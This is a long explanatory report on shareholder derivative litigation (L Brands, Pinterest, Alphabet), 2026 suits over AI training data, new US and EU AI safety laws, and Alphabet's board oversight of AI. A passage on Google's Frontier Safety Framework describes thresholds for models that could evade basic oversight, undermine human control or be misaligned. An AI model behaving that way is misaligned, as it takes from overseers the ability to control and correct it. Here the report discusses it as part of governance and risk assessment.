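In May 2020 a shareholder sued L Brands founder Leslie Wexner, marketing chief Edward Razek and a former director, alleging that they had let a "culture of harassment" grow until the company could not sell Victoria's Secret for anything near its true value. Oregon's public pension fund and other shareholders also accused the board of failing to investigate Wexner's close ties to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The board appointed a special committee that July, the parties paused the litigation, and a year later they settled through mediation.

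L Brands promised clearer harassment policies, a better complaint process, training for staff and directors, and committee charters that made the board responsible for the reforms. The Oregon Department of Justice (2021) described the $90 million as "company funds". L Brands was about to split in two, and each successor company took on $45 million of the commitment, OPB (2021) reported. The settlement also released former employees from nondisclosure agreements. This had immediate value because they could speak about what had happened to them, regardless of whether the company spent the money well.

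Pinterest's case began when two former employees, both Black women, publicly complained of discrimination. The company's former chief operating officer, Françoise Brougher, brought a separate discrimination suit, which Pinterest settled for $22.5 million, according to Law Street Media's *Settlement Moves Ahead in Pinterest Derivative Litigation Over Discriminatory Practices*. A special committee of the board commissioned 350 interviews with current and former staff and proposed reforms in December 2020. The shareholders settled eleven months later for some additional reforms and the $50 million budget. Three of their law firms had also worked on Alphabet's misconduct settlement.

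Judge William Alsup approved the deal but bluntly stated his doubts in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Final Settlement Approval and Attorney's Fees* (2022). He feared that the reforms would be "mainly cosmetic", since the board had already started many of them and no defendant was paying anything. For example, Pinterest had promised not to enforce its nondisclosure agreements but did not have to tell the people who had signed them. He also wrote of the $50 million that "a budget is not a fund". Ordinary shareholders gave him little help in judging the deal, as only one person objected after the administrator sent out more than 264,000 notices.

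In the Pinterest settlement, the shareholders' lawyers asked for $5.4 million, twice what they said their hours were worth. Judge Alsup awarded them $2.5 million and said they might get more in two years if they could show that the settlement had done some good. Until then, they had to file a public report every six months on each reform that went beyond the special committee's own, with the company's audits and spending figures attached. Pinterest's lawyer, Boris Feldman, who later defended Alphabet's antitrust settlement, had objected that the court "should not be our corporate overseer for the next 10 years". Frankel, who covered the ruling for Reuters, knew of no earlier derivative case in which a judge had tied part of the fee to results.

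In November 2024 Alsup said he was "satisfied" with both sides' efforts and awarded another $2.5 million, according to Law360's *In re Pinterest Derivative Litigation*. The lawyers received almost as much as they had originally requested, but they had to wait and write reports to get it. Neither of Alphabet's recent settlements gave anyone outside the company a comparable reason to check on it. However, the Pinterest arrangement covered only two years out of ten, and the lawyers writing the reports could earn more if the news was good. The judge's satisfaction is better evidence that Pinterest kept its promises than that it discriminates less.

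### What researchers have measured

Ferris, Jandik and colleagues (2007), in *Derivative Lawsuits as a Corporate Governance Mechanism*, studied how boards changed around the time shareholders filed derivative suits. The proportion of outside directors rose, and the researchers concluded that these suits can improve governance and are less frivolous than critics claim.

They also found that shareholders were more likely to sue companies where managers' interests probably clashed with their own. That makes the result hard to interpret, because such companies already had more to fix. A board in the middle of a scandal may bring in outsiders to please regulators or large investors, whether or not anyone sues. A simple comparison of boards before and after a suit can show that they changed, but not why. A more independent board also doesn't necessarily oversee the company better.

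Erickson (2010), in *Corporate Governance in the Courtroom*, examined the court records of 182 derivative suits filed in federal courts between July 2005 and June 2006. Of the 141 that involved public companies, judges dismissed 60, shareholders dropped 31, the parties settled 42 and eight were still pending.

Thirty-five of the settlements included governance terms, while only 18 brought the company a meaningful financial gain. Sixteen of those 18 came from a scandal at the time over backdated stock options, in which companies put false early dates on executives' options to make them more valuable. Two of the other 101 suits produced a meaningful gain. The figures are good evidence of what shareholders obtained, but they cover a single year with an unusual wave of cases and do not measure how companies behaved afterwards.

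More recent settlements look similar. *Parallel Derivative Action Settlement Outcomes* (Bulan, Davis and Hingorani, 2026) examined 164 derivative settlements between 2019 and mid-2026 in cases where investors had also brought a securities class action over the same events. Of these settlements, 93% included governance terms and 24% included money for the company. The median payment, when there was one, was $9.2 million.

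*Piling On?*, by Choi, Erickson and Pritchard, studied derivative suits that ran alongside securities class actions filed between mid-2005 and the end of 2008. Of the settlements in that sample, 21% included money, so the share has hardly changed since. The D&O Diary described large cash payments as a regular feature of newer derivative settlements. The stable share and the large payments can both be true if payments have grown in the few settlements that include them.

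Bulan and colleagues also found that US securities regulators had taken action in 26% of the cases with a monetary payment and 14% of those without one. Perhaps a regulator's findings give shareholders more bargaining power, or perhaps regulators and shareholders both target the worst conduct. The sample isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. It also excludes suits that judges dismissed, so it can't be used to estimate a shareholder's chances of success when filing a suit.

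To test cause and effect, other researchers have used the universal demand laws passed by some US states, which require a shareholder always to ask the board to sue first, even when that looks futile. If these laws make suits harder to bring, researchers can estimate the effect by comparing companies in those states with companies elsewhere, before and after the change. The finance scholar Ian Appel made this comparison in *Governance by Litigation* (2019) and found that companies adopted more provisions shielding managers from shareholders after the laws passed. That would suggest that the threat of a suit had been restraining managers.

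Nam Nguyen, Hieu Phan and Eunju Lee studied the same laws and reached a less favorable view of litigation. They found that companies became more valuable after the laws passed, according to the National Law Review's *Does Requiring Shareholder Demand Increase Firm Value?* Both findings could be right if suits restrain managers but cost companies more than that restraint is worth.

The method may not work at all. *The Need to Validate Exogenous Shocks* (Toynbee, 2021) describes a study by Toynbee and three co-authors of derivative suits against US public companies from 1996 to 2015. The study found that the laws had no significant effect on how often shareholders sued. Such suits were rare in the affected states both before and after the laws passed, and shareholders can still challenge a board's refusal of their demand.

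Managers might have behaved differently because they felt safer, so the study also tested for changes in accounting, disclosure, pay and governance. It found some, but the results shifted with small adjustments to the statistics, and several of the changes had begun before the laws took effect. More than twenty papers had relied on this method. The best-known attempt to show that the threat of derivative suits improves governance therefore relies on laws that may not have changed that threat.

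*Do the Merits Matter?* points out that researchers can almost never observe managers' wrongdoing directly, so they usually study only companies that were sued. The backdating scandal was an exception because it left traces in public data on share prices and option grants. Of 255 companies in the sample that appeared on a public list of backdaters, shareholders sued 161, and courts dismissed only 33 of those suits outright. Suits seem to do better when the wrongdoing is on record. This evidence helps show whether shareholders sue the right companies, but not whether those companies then reform.

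None of these designs isolates oversight claims, which are a small share of derivative suits. Toynbee reports that stand-alone derivative suits mostly concern excessive pay, bad mergers and deals with insiders. Even a reliable average across all derivative suits would therefore be a poor guide to what happens after a suit over safety or compliance.

### Are the reforms cosmetic?

Critics argue that everyone who negotiates a settlement made up of governance terms has a reason to describe its reforms as valuable. The directors are released from the claims without paying, the lawyers get their fee, and the company may have to cover both sides' legal costs. Alsup called this "a recurring problem in derivative shareholder actions".

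Erickson found many reforms that were hard to take seriously. Fourteen settlements had terms on directors' attendance at meetings, but none of the companies had a documented attendance problem. The drug-testing company SFBC International agreed that its independent directors would meet without management, a policy its board had adopted years before. The shareholder listed this among the "most significant provisions". Erickson saw "a specific solution to someone else's problem" in the settlement of another company, which was accused of approving bad deals with insiders and promised not to reprice stock options without its independent directors' approval.

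Many settlements included the same terms, whatever had gone wrong: more independent directors, a lead independent director, and limits on how many other boards a director could join. Erickson thought that activist investors were using lawsuits to spread their preferred practices. The practices might still be good, but most research had found no link between independent directors and a company's performance. As Erickson conceded, those studies measured financial results, not misconduct, so they do not show that independent directors are useless as a check on misconduct. Bulan and colleagues still list all three terms among the common ones for 2019 to 2026.

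This criticism only partly fits Alphabet. Its severance rules and compliance committee responded to the shareholders' complaints, and The D&O Diary found the 2020 terms unusually detailed. The charge of repeating existing practice is harder to dismiss, because Alphabet had started or designed many of the reforms in both recent settlements before signing the agreements.

Lawyers' fees for ordinary governance terms are also fairly small. Among the settlements that Bulan and colleagues studied, the median fee was $0.8 million when the company received no money and $3.1 million when it did. The fees at L Brands and in Alphabet's antitrust case were more than twenty times the $0.8 million median. These were bigger companies, and the antitrust case took years, but both settlements also included a large spending pledge. At Pinterest, the lawyers defended their request partly as a modest share of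 the $50 million, but Alsup judged it by their hours instead, as Judge Lin apparently did later in the antitrust case.

The main reply is that a lawsuit can change behaviour even if nobody pays damages. In *Law and Reputation* (2020) and later work on oversight claims, the law professor Roy Shapira argues that litigation disciplines companies largely by producing information. Inspection demands, sworn testimony and judges' opinions reveal how directors behaved, and directors care about their reputations even when insurers pay.

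The cases here give that argument mixed support. Meta's shareholders obtained more than nine million pages of documents and questioned Mark Zuckerberg under oath, according to PPC Land, but the settlement ended the trial before he could testify in public. Most of what lawyers learn this way stays confidential. Inspection demands have probably done more to inform outsiders, because lawyers quote the records in their complaints, which is how the one-line emails approving Amit Singhal's exit package became public. But the press had already reported the payouts, and the staff walkout, not a suit, ended forced arbitration of harassment claims at Google.

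Reporting lines may matter more than publicity. Boeing's directors responded far faster to the 2024 blowout than to the first 737 MAX crash, through a safety committee that had not existed at the time of the crash. That is a real change in how the board works, although the factory's problems continued. It is hard to say how much the suit contributed, because Boeing set up the committee two years before it settled, while its planes were grounded and regulators were investigating.

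At Alphabet, the antitrust suit probably did produce the risk and compliance committee, but the committee is too new for anyone to tell whether it has made a difference. Lin did not expect the committee to deal fully with the allegation that insiders had captured the board. She found it "hard to imagine what reform would take it on" directly, according to the transcript from the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

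## The first shareholder suits over AI training data

Shareholders began using derivative suits against AI developers in earnest in 2026, and the early suits concern copyright and privacy, not safety. On April 24, a union pension fund sued Adobe's leaders for letting the company train language models on pirated books. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Consolidated copyright complaint v. Adobe in Lyon lawsuit filed* (2026) called that suit novel. A second shareholder made similar claims in June, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Adobe directors, officers sued again by shareholders* (2026). ABA Journal's *Big Tech companies facing new wave of lawsuits over copyright and AI* counts three such suits against executives at Adobe and Microsoft. Suits followed at Apple in August and at Alphabet in November.

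### Rosen v. Pichai

On November 11, 2026, shareholder Phil Rosen sued 13 of Alphabet's directors and officers in federal court in San Jose, California. The defendants are the ten directors, including Larry Page, Sergey Brin and Sundar Pichai, and three other executives: finance chief Anat Ashkenazi, president Ruth Porat and chief legal officer Kent Walker. Rosen's lead lawyer is Francis Bottini, who also co-led the 2019 California suits over executive misconduct.

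Rosen accuses the defendants of adopting "an unlawful business strategy" of building Google's AI on material it had no right to use. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026) sets out what he says Google took:

- **Books**, from Z-Library, an online library of pirated copies.
- **Images**, through LAION-400M and LAION-5B, which are huge lists of links to captioned pictures, and a tool called img2dataset that downloads them.
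- **Music**, including recordings, compositions and lyrics, from YouTube and from Magenta, Google's research project on AI and music.
- **Voices**, from "hundreds of thousands of hours" of recorded speech. Google allegedly extracted the speakers' voiceprints without the written notice and consent that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires.

The products at issue include the Gemini chatbot, the Imagen image generator and the Lyria music generator. For Imagen, Rosen relies on Google's May 2022 statement that it had used LAION-400M.

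Rosen argues that the directors had warning from earlier lawsuits. Writers and artists sued Google over AI training in July 2023 and April 2024, and musicians sued in March 2026. Google had also paid $100 million to settle one biometric case, *Rivera v. Google*, and $8.75 million to settle others over schoolchildren's voices and faces. Rosen also cites suits against other AI developers. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* quotes him calling all of these suits a "tidal wave of litigation".

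Rosen is suing for breach of fiduciary duty, unjust enrichment and misleading proxy statements. *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026) reports that he wants unspecified damages for Alphabet and the return of executives' pay. He also wants the court to order governance changes, including "effective oversight of compliance with copyright and BIPA laws". Part of what he asks for already exists, because Alphabet's board has had a committee for legal compliance since October 2025.

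The case has barely started. Alphabet had filed no response as of November 29, and no judge has ruled on anything. (The suit is separate from an October class action over the delay of Gemini 3.5 Pro, described in Law360's *Alphabet Hit With Investor Suit Over Gemini Release Lag*, in which investors are suing for their own losses.)

### A charge of deliberate lawbreaking

A typical oversight claim alleges that directors failed to stop other people from breaking the law. Rosen mainly alleges that Alphabet's leaders chose to break it. He says they followed an "ask forgiveness not approval" model when they could have used a clean dataset.

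This theory rests on the principle from the Massey Energy case that directors may not knowingly let a company break the law, even for profit. Suppose Google earned $10 billion from models trained on pirated books and later paid authors $1 billion. As a business decision, that would look excellent. If the directors knew the copying was illegal, though, they were disloyal, and neither the business judgment rule nor a charter clause would protect them. (Working out Alphabet's damages would be awkward, since the company came out ahead.)

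Rosen therefore has to show that Google broke the law, that the directors knew what the company was doing and that they knew it was illegal. Their knowledge that it was illegal is the hardest to prove because, as in the antitrust suit, directors who honestly believed in the company's legal defence would not have acted in bad faith.

The proxy claim avoids some of this difficulty because many courts require only carelessness, not bad faith. Section 14(a) of the Securities Exchange Act and Rule 14a-9 prohibit misleading statements in the documents that companies send shareholders before a vote. Rosen alleges that Alphabet told investors about "responsible AI" while concealing how Google got its data.

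The proxy claim also lets Rosen sue in federal court, which can then hear his state-law claims too. If a judge dismisses the proxy claim early, the other claims may have to move to a state court.

The founders' voting power is a problem for this claim. In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by minority shareholders whose votes were not needed to approve a merger. Page and Brin together can decide any ordinary vote at Alphabet, so the defendants can argue that fuller disclosure would not have changed the outcome.

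### The complaint against Apple

Rosen, represented by the same two lawyers, had sued 14 current and former Apple leaders on August 14. Much of Bottini and Wissbroecker's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) against Apple reappears in the Alphabet complaint. Both begin with an "unlawful business strategy", then use the phrase "ask forgiveness not approval", and assign the audit committee "heightened responsibilities to identify, assess, and mitigate risks". Both also include the "tidal wave" and the hundreds of thousands of hours of speech.

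Some of this wording goes back even further, to April's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) against Adobe's leaders. David Wissbroecker, Bottini's co-counsel, signed that complaint while at another firm, Grant & Eisenhofer. The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026) reports that it included the "ask forgiveness" line and the argument about a clean dataset.

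The Apple and Alphabet complaints also share a mistake. The AI company Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to book authors to resolve *Bartz v. Anthropic*, but in both complaints Rosen states that it paid the money to resolve a suit by the music publisher Concord. The Apple complaint shows the confusion, because it lists the *Bartz* docket number with Concord's name.

The facts about each company's products do differ:

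| | Apple | Alphabet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length of complaint | 60 pages | 74 pages |
| Books | Books3, a set of about 196,640 pirated books | Z-Library |
| Other works | 70.8 million clips from YouTube videos | Images from LAION lists; music from YouTube and Magenta |
| Voice products | Siri, Personal Voice, audiobook narration | Google Assistant, Gemini Live, NotebookLM |
| Earlier settlements cited | $95 million over Siri recordings | $100 million and $8.75 million in biometric cases |

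In the Apple case, Rosen describes at length how YouTube protects its videos from copying and accuses Apple of getting around those protections. In the Alphabet case, by contrast, YouTube's owner is accused of taking music from the site.

Reusing a complaint is not improper, and companies that trained on similar data can expect similar suits. But a derivative complaint needs specific facts about individual directors, which a plaintiff cannot copy from a suit against another company. The Apple complaint is weak on this point. Rosen alleges that every Apple officer he sued was "personally involved" in the details of the training datasets, including Deirdre O'Brien, even though she runs Apple's stores and human resources.

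The legal standard also differs. Apple is a California corporation, and California does not let a company's charter excuse directors for "reckless disregard" of their duties or for an unexcused "pattern of inattention". Rosen's allegation that Apple's leaders "knew or should have known" about the litigation might help his case under that rule. In Delaware, "should have known" describes carelessness, so the same allegation would do little to help a suit against Alphabet's directors.

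### Customer data and AI at T-Mobile

Delaware's Court of Chancery had already dismissed one derivative suit about AI training, *Harper v. Sievert*, in May 2024. In 2021 a hacker stole personal data on more than 76 million people from the phone company T-Mobile, which later agreed to pay $350 million to settle customers' claims. Jenna Harper, a shareholder, blamed the influence of Deutsche Telekom, the German company that controls T-Mobile. She alleged that it wanted customer data pooled to train AI and that T-Mobile's directors agreed, although pooling made the data easier to steal.

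Harper's theory was thus closer to disloyalty than to inattention. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock, who had also dismissed the SolarWinds suit, held that Harper had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile. The complaint lacked specific facts from which he could infer that the directors had acted in bad faith by putting Deutsche Telekom's interests ahead of T-Mobile's. A phone company might also want to pool data for AI for its own reasons.

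Rosen has one advantage over Harper. T-Mobile's losses came from a crime by an outsider, whereas Rosen accuses Google itself of breaking the law, so Alphabet's directors cannot simply call the matter a business risk. But Harper could point to a controlling shareholder with a separate business that stood to benefit, while Page and Brin benefit from Google's AI mainly as Alphabet shareholders, like all the others. Rosen must also, like Harper, connect what the company did with data to what each director knew and intended.

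### What the directors could believe about fair use

Google's obvious defence in the copyright cases is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the copy serves a new purpose and whether it harms the market for the original. Even if Google loses on fair use, directors who believed in good faith that the doctrine covered AI training did not knowingly break the law.

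Two rulings in June 2025 made that belief reasonable for much AI training. In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup, who had also handled the Pinterest settlement, held that training Anthropic's models on books was fair use. Two days later, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the same question in *Kadrey v. Meta*, although he thought other authors might win with better evidence of harm to their market. *Kadrey* is the first case on Rosen's list of warnings to Apple's directors, even though Meta won on fair use.

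Google's own record in court by then was mixed. Bloomberg Law's *Google Wins Partial Victory in AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that in September 2025 Judge Eumi Lee dismissed claims over ten Google models, not including Gemini, because the plaintiffs had not connected their works to those models. She let other infringement claims proceed but dismissed every claim against Alphabet as Google's parent. A director could fairly have read the ruling as encouraging, though the dismissal of claims against Alphabet does not block a derivative suit, since a loss at Google is a loss for Alphabet.

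Alsup refused to excuse Anthropic for keeping a central library of pirated books, and Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion. After that, a director who learned that Google was holding pirated copies would have found it much harder to justify doing nothing. In July 2026 publishers accused Google of using works from pirate sites and from behind paywalls, according to The Wire's *Several book publishers sue Google for stealing copyrighted work*.

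Rosen would have a better case if he narrowed it. His complaint covers everything since January 2023, when the law on AI training was almost entirely unsettled. A claim that directors knew after June 2025 that Google had pirated books, and let it keep using them, would be much closer to knowing illegality. He would still need evidence that someone told the directors.

The voice allegations may be stronger in one respect, because fair use is no defence to a biometric privacy claim. Google paid $100 million under the Illinois law, so it could hardly say it did not know what the law required. But *Rivera* concerned face recognition in Google Photos, and the directors could argue that training a speech model on recordings differs from collecting voiceprints to identify people, and that nobody had told them otherwise.

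Most of the other biometric suits are weak evidence that Alphabet's board was warned. The Apple complaint lists seven filed in one Illinois federal court in 2026, including one against Alphabet. Their docket numbers all fall within 140 of each other, so they were probably filed within a short time, perhaps by lawyers working together. They also came after Google had trained many of the models at issue. A suit against Nvidia or Microsoft concerns another company's conduct, so it is unlikely to meet the red-flag test from the second Boeing case.

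### The buyback theory

Between April 2023 and November 2025, Alphabet spent $169.6 billion buying back 1.147 billion of its own shares. Rosen argues that Alphabet paid "artificially inflated prices" because investors did not know about the legal risk in Google's AI. If the price had been inflated by 1%, Alphabet would have overpaid by about $1.7 billion.

The risk was fairly public, which complicates Rosen's case. Writers and artists sued Google in July 2023, about three months into the buyback period, and Rosen himself insists that the lawsuits against AI companies were widely reported. That publicity makes it easier to argue that directors knew of the warnings, but harder to argue that the stock market did not.

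Alphabet also paid an average of about $148 a share, and the stock was trading above $250 by November 2025, so the purchases look like a bargain so far. The price could still have been inflated when Alphabet bought, but Rosen would need some way to measure the inflation, such as a fall in the price when investors learned the truth.

### Disqualifying five directors

Rosen's first serious test will probably be demand futility. Even if a judge disqualified Page, Brin and Pichai, Rosen would need two more directors disqualified, and the founders' voting power alone will not achieve that.

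The directors most likely to have known about copyright risk are the three members of the audit committee, Roger Ferguson, Marty Chávez and Robin Washington. They also make up the newer Risk and Compliance Committee, so they presumably received any reports on copyright risk that reached the board. That makes it plausible that they knew something, but it doesn't amount to an allegation of what they knew.

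At least one document on the subject was addressed to both shareholders and the board. PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* records a shareholder proposal asking the company to assess the risks of "unethical or improper usage of external data" in AI. But a request for a report about "real or potential" misuse does not amount to notice of an actual violation.

Board minutes would help Rosen much more. Bottini had them when he drafted the 2019 *Consolidated Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, but Rosen relies on his lawyers' investigation and says he expects to find more evidence in discovery. He may never reach discovery if he cannot disqualify enough directors first. Based on what is publicly known, I expect a judge to dismiss the fiduciary claims, possibly with permission to try again.

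### The Oklahoma fund's privacy suit

The Oklahoma Law Enforcement Retirement System had sued Alphabet's leaders over privacy in the same federal court in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Sued by Oklahoma Pension Over Privacy Breaches* (2026) describes a more conventional oversight claim than Rosen's. The pension fund alleges that privacy is mission-critical for Alphabet, that regulators repeatedly punished the company for violations, and that the board and its audit committee provided only the appearance of oversight.

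The fund's list of warnings starts with Google's early practice of reading users' emails, its collection of private data from home Wi-Fi networks, and Google Buzz. It continues with record penalties over children's data on YouTube and more than €600 million in French fines. State attorneys general also brought cases over location tracking and "Incognito Mode" that cost Alphabet more than $2 billion. The fund alleges newer violations too, such as illegally sharing Americans' private information with foreign entities and breaking promises about location data related to reproductive health.

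The fund has stronger grounds than Rosen does. Regulators repeatedly took action against Alphabet itself, and the company paid. As in the Meta case, the fund can point to large losses and legal obligations the directors must have heard about. It still has to connect particular directors to particular violations and address what the board did in response.

Delaware's usual three-year limit on filing claims may reduce how much the fund can recover. The fund complains of violations that continued through 2020, 2021 and 2022, so it would need to show that they went on later or that something paused the filing period.

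The other obstacle is the 2020 settlement. The fund wants to hold the directors responsible for the $350 million that Alphabet paid to settle a class action over the Google+ bug. In that suit, which an appeals court had revived, investors alleged that Alphabet had not told them about privacy failures. The 2020 settlement released derivative claims over the bug, so it probably bars Alphabet from recovering any of the $350 million from its directors.

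The same settlement could help the fund's claims over the newer violations, because it required regular committee meetings on compliance and privacy. The minutes may be the fund's best evidence if those meetings were perfunctory. But if the minutes show that the directors discussed these problems and pressed management to fix them, the suit will probably fail, as the second Boeing suit did.

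## AI safety duties and warning signs at Alphabet

The suits over training data and privacy accuse Alphabet's directors of letting the company break copyright and personal data laws, most of which are years old. Laws on the safety of advanced AI are much newer. The European Union's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025 and California's law in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. Before these laws, a shareholder who thought Google was building dangerous AI could cite little more than Google's own promises.

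### What the laws require

The three state laws put their heaviest duties on companies that train the most powerful models and earn more than $500 million a year. Google earns far more than that, and its largest Gemini models almost certainly use enough computing power to qualify.

California's SB 53 requires Google to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and to review it every year. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, Google must also publish a report on a frontier model's capabilities, intended uses and risk assessments before releasing or modifying the model. Google has 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger.

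The law also penalises a large developer that does not follow its own framework, so promises that Google used to make voluntarily can now have legal force.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Legislators also softened the bill before passing it. Among other changes, they lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million and exempted false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

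California's *SB 53* requires large developers to let employees report catastrophic dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. But the developer is probably Google LLC, an Alphabet subsidiary, so Alphabet could argue that the law does not require the reports to reach its board. *SB 53* also exempts incident reports from the public records law, so shareholders cannot get them from the state.

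New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The state later cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the firm's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

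Illinois has the same maximum penalties, and only its attorney general can enforce the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The law's reporting deadline is 72 hours, according to Gadget Review's *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, which was written before the governor signed the bill. The main new requirement is an annual audit. California and New York do not require developers to hire an independent auditor, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits start in 2028, and an auditor's finding that Google was breaking the law would be a far clearer warning than most of those now on the public record.

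The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. For models powerful enough to pose "systemic risk", developers must also test for dangers, reduce them, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Google has signed a voluntary code of practice that sets reporting deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm, including ten days if someone dies. The European Commission has been able to fine developers under these rules since August 2026.

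### Penalties compared with Alphabet's revenue

Alphabet's revenue in 2025 was $402.8 billion, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The last column of the table shows how long the company takes, at that rate, to bring in revenue equal to each maximum penalty.

| Law | In force | Main safety duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty | Equivalent revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
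| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework, report on each new model, channel for employees' warnings | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | $1 million per violation | 78 seconds |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety protocols | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 78 seconds, then about 4 minutes |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027; audits from 2028 | Published safety practices, annual independent audit | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | 78 seconds, then about 4 minutes |
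| EU AI Act | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | Testing, risk reduction, security, documentation | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | 11 days |

The state penalties are very small for Alphabet. Even a thousand violations at the $3 million rate would cost less than 1% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be about $12.1 billion, roughly 9% of Alphabet's 2025 profit and more than the European Commission's antitrust fines against Google between 2017 and 2019. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, but of the four laws, only the EU's could cause a loss that Alphabet's investors would notice.

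The state laws could still matter to a court because Delaware judges distinguish between breaking the law and taking business risks, and a small fine can establish a violation as well as a large one can. But those laws may not last, since President Trump has issued an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI.

### Google's own safety thresholds

The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, sets out how Google DeepMind, Alphabet's main AI laboratory, handles severe risks. The first version appeared in May 2024, before any of the four laws applied.

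The framework centers on "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. A model reaches one of these levels if it can give people with modest resources significant help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Others concern cyberattacks, manipulating people on a large scale, and speeding up or automating AI research.

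The April 2026 version added lower "tracked capability levels". A model reaches one of these if it is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google must then periodically assess the risk that the model is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend.

For a critical level, the process has four main steps:

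1. Google tests a new frontier model before its first outside release to see how close it is to each level.
2. If the model passes an earlier alert threshold, Google analyses the danger and prepares a response. It can also move the alert threshold if it decides the model is still far from the critical level.
3. If the model reaches the critical level, Google adds safeguards, tests them and writes a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
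4. "The appropriate governance function" decides whether it agrees. Google releases the model only if it does. For models that can speed up AI research, high-risk uses inside the company need the same approval.

Google can keep developing a model that reaches a critical level as long as it judges that its security against theft is adequate. The safeguards on how people use the model can come later. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker protections, Google may also conclude that its own release would add little danger. That is reasonable when one company's caution would not keep a capability out of the wrong hands, but it also means that one careless developer can lower the standard for the others.

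Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments involve "some level of subjective analysis". Because the science is young, rigid rules might quickly become useless or even harmful. But leaving room for judgment also makes the framework hard to violate. A regulator could easily show that Google skipped a required test or released a model without approval, but would struggle to show that it was wrong to judge a risk acceptable.

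If a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities. The framework contains no similar commitment to tell Alphabet's directors. Its three-sentence governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures", but not whether any of these lead to the board. "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review new versions, and these could be a board committee or a group of managers. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the section "thin" and criticises the framework for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

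Google also publishes model cards, which briefly describe a model's abilities and safety tests, along with longer technical reports and an annual report on responsible AI. Publishing these documents does not show that Alphabet's directors read them.

### What the board is supposed to see

Shareholders asked Alphabet in 2026 to make its Audit Committee formally responsible for overseeing AI. The board opposed the idea and explained in the proxy statement who was already doing the work. According to Alphabet, the full board has "ultimate oversight" of AI strategy and risk, and discusses AI strategy "regularly and extensively". Three committees help:

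- The Risk and Compliance Committee, created under the antitrust settlement, covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including AI risks "as needed".
- The Audit Committee covers financial matters and the reliability and capacity of Alphabet's infrastructure.
- The compensation committee covers leadership development, including AI talent.

None of the three committees' charters mentions AI. The Risk and Compliance Committee's general remit is broad enough to include AI safety, but under the charter Alphabet adopted in October 2025, the committee is not responsible for risks that the full board oversees directly. Since the board says it oversees AI itself, the committee could consider AI safety outside its responsibility. The *Audit Committee Charter* refers to "major risk exposures", which could cover almost any risk. The *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation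 Committee Charter* deals with pay, succession and the workplace, and has little to do with model safety.

The public record was slightly more specific two years earlier. Alphabet's *2024 Proxy Statement* (2024) said that regular reports from senior management and the Audit and Compliance Committee kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI. That committee lost its compliance work in the October 2025 reorganisation. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter from the Canadian investor group behind the AI oversight proposal, says the reorganisation also removed language about civil and human rights from the committee's charter.

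The board has a fair argument for overseeing AI itself instead of assigning it to a committee. AI is now part of nearly everything Alphabet does, and ten directors may follow it better than a three-member committee that already handles the audit. Alphabet's directors are also unusually technical. They include the company's two founders, both computer scientists, and the board's chair, John Hennessy, who is also a computer scientist. Adding AI to a committee's charter also wouldn't guarantee that the committee asks difficult questions about it.

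But the board's description is mostly about strategy, which could mean chips, products and competitors. It does not indicate how often directors discuss dangerous capabilities, whether they receive safety test results, or who must tell them when a model passes a threshold. SHARE makes a similar complaint about Google's 2025 decision to drop its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, because the group could not tell whether the board had known about the change.

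Other large companies are more explicit about who oversees AI. SHARE cites a survey by the proxy adviser Glass Lewis in which 63% of the hundred largest listed US companies had given AI oversight to a specific committee. It also says Microsoft and Meta have written AI into a committee's charter.

### How shareholders voted on AI oversight

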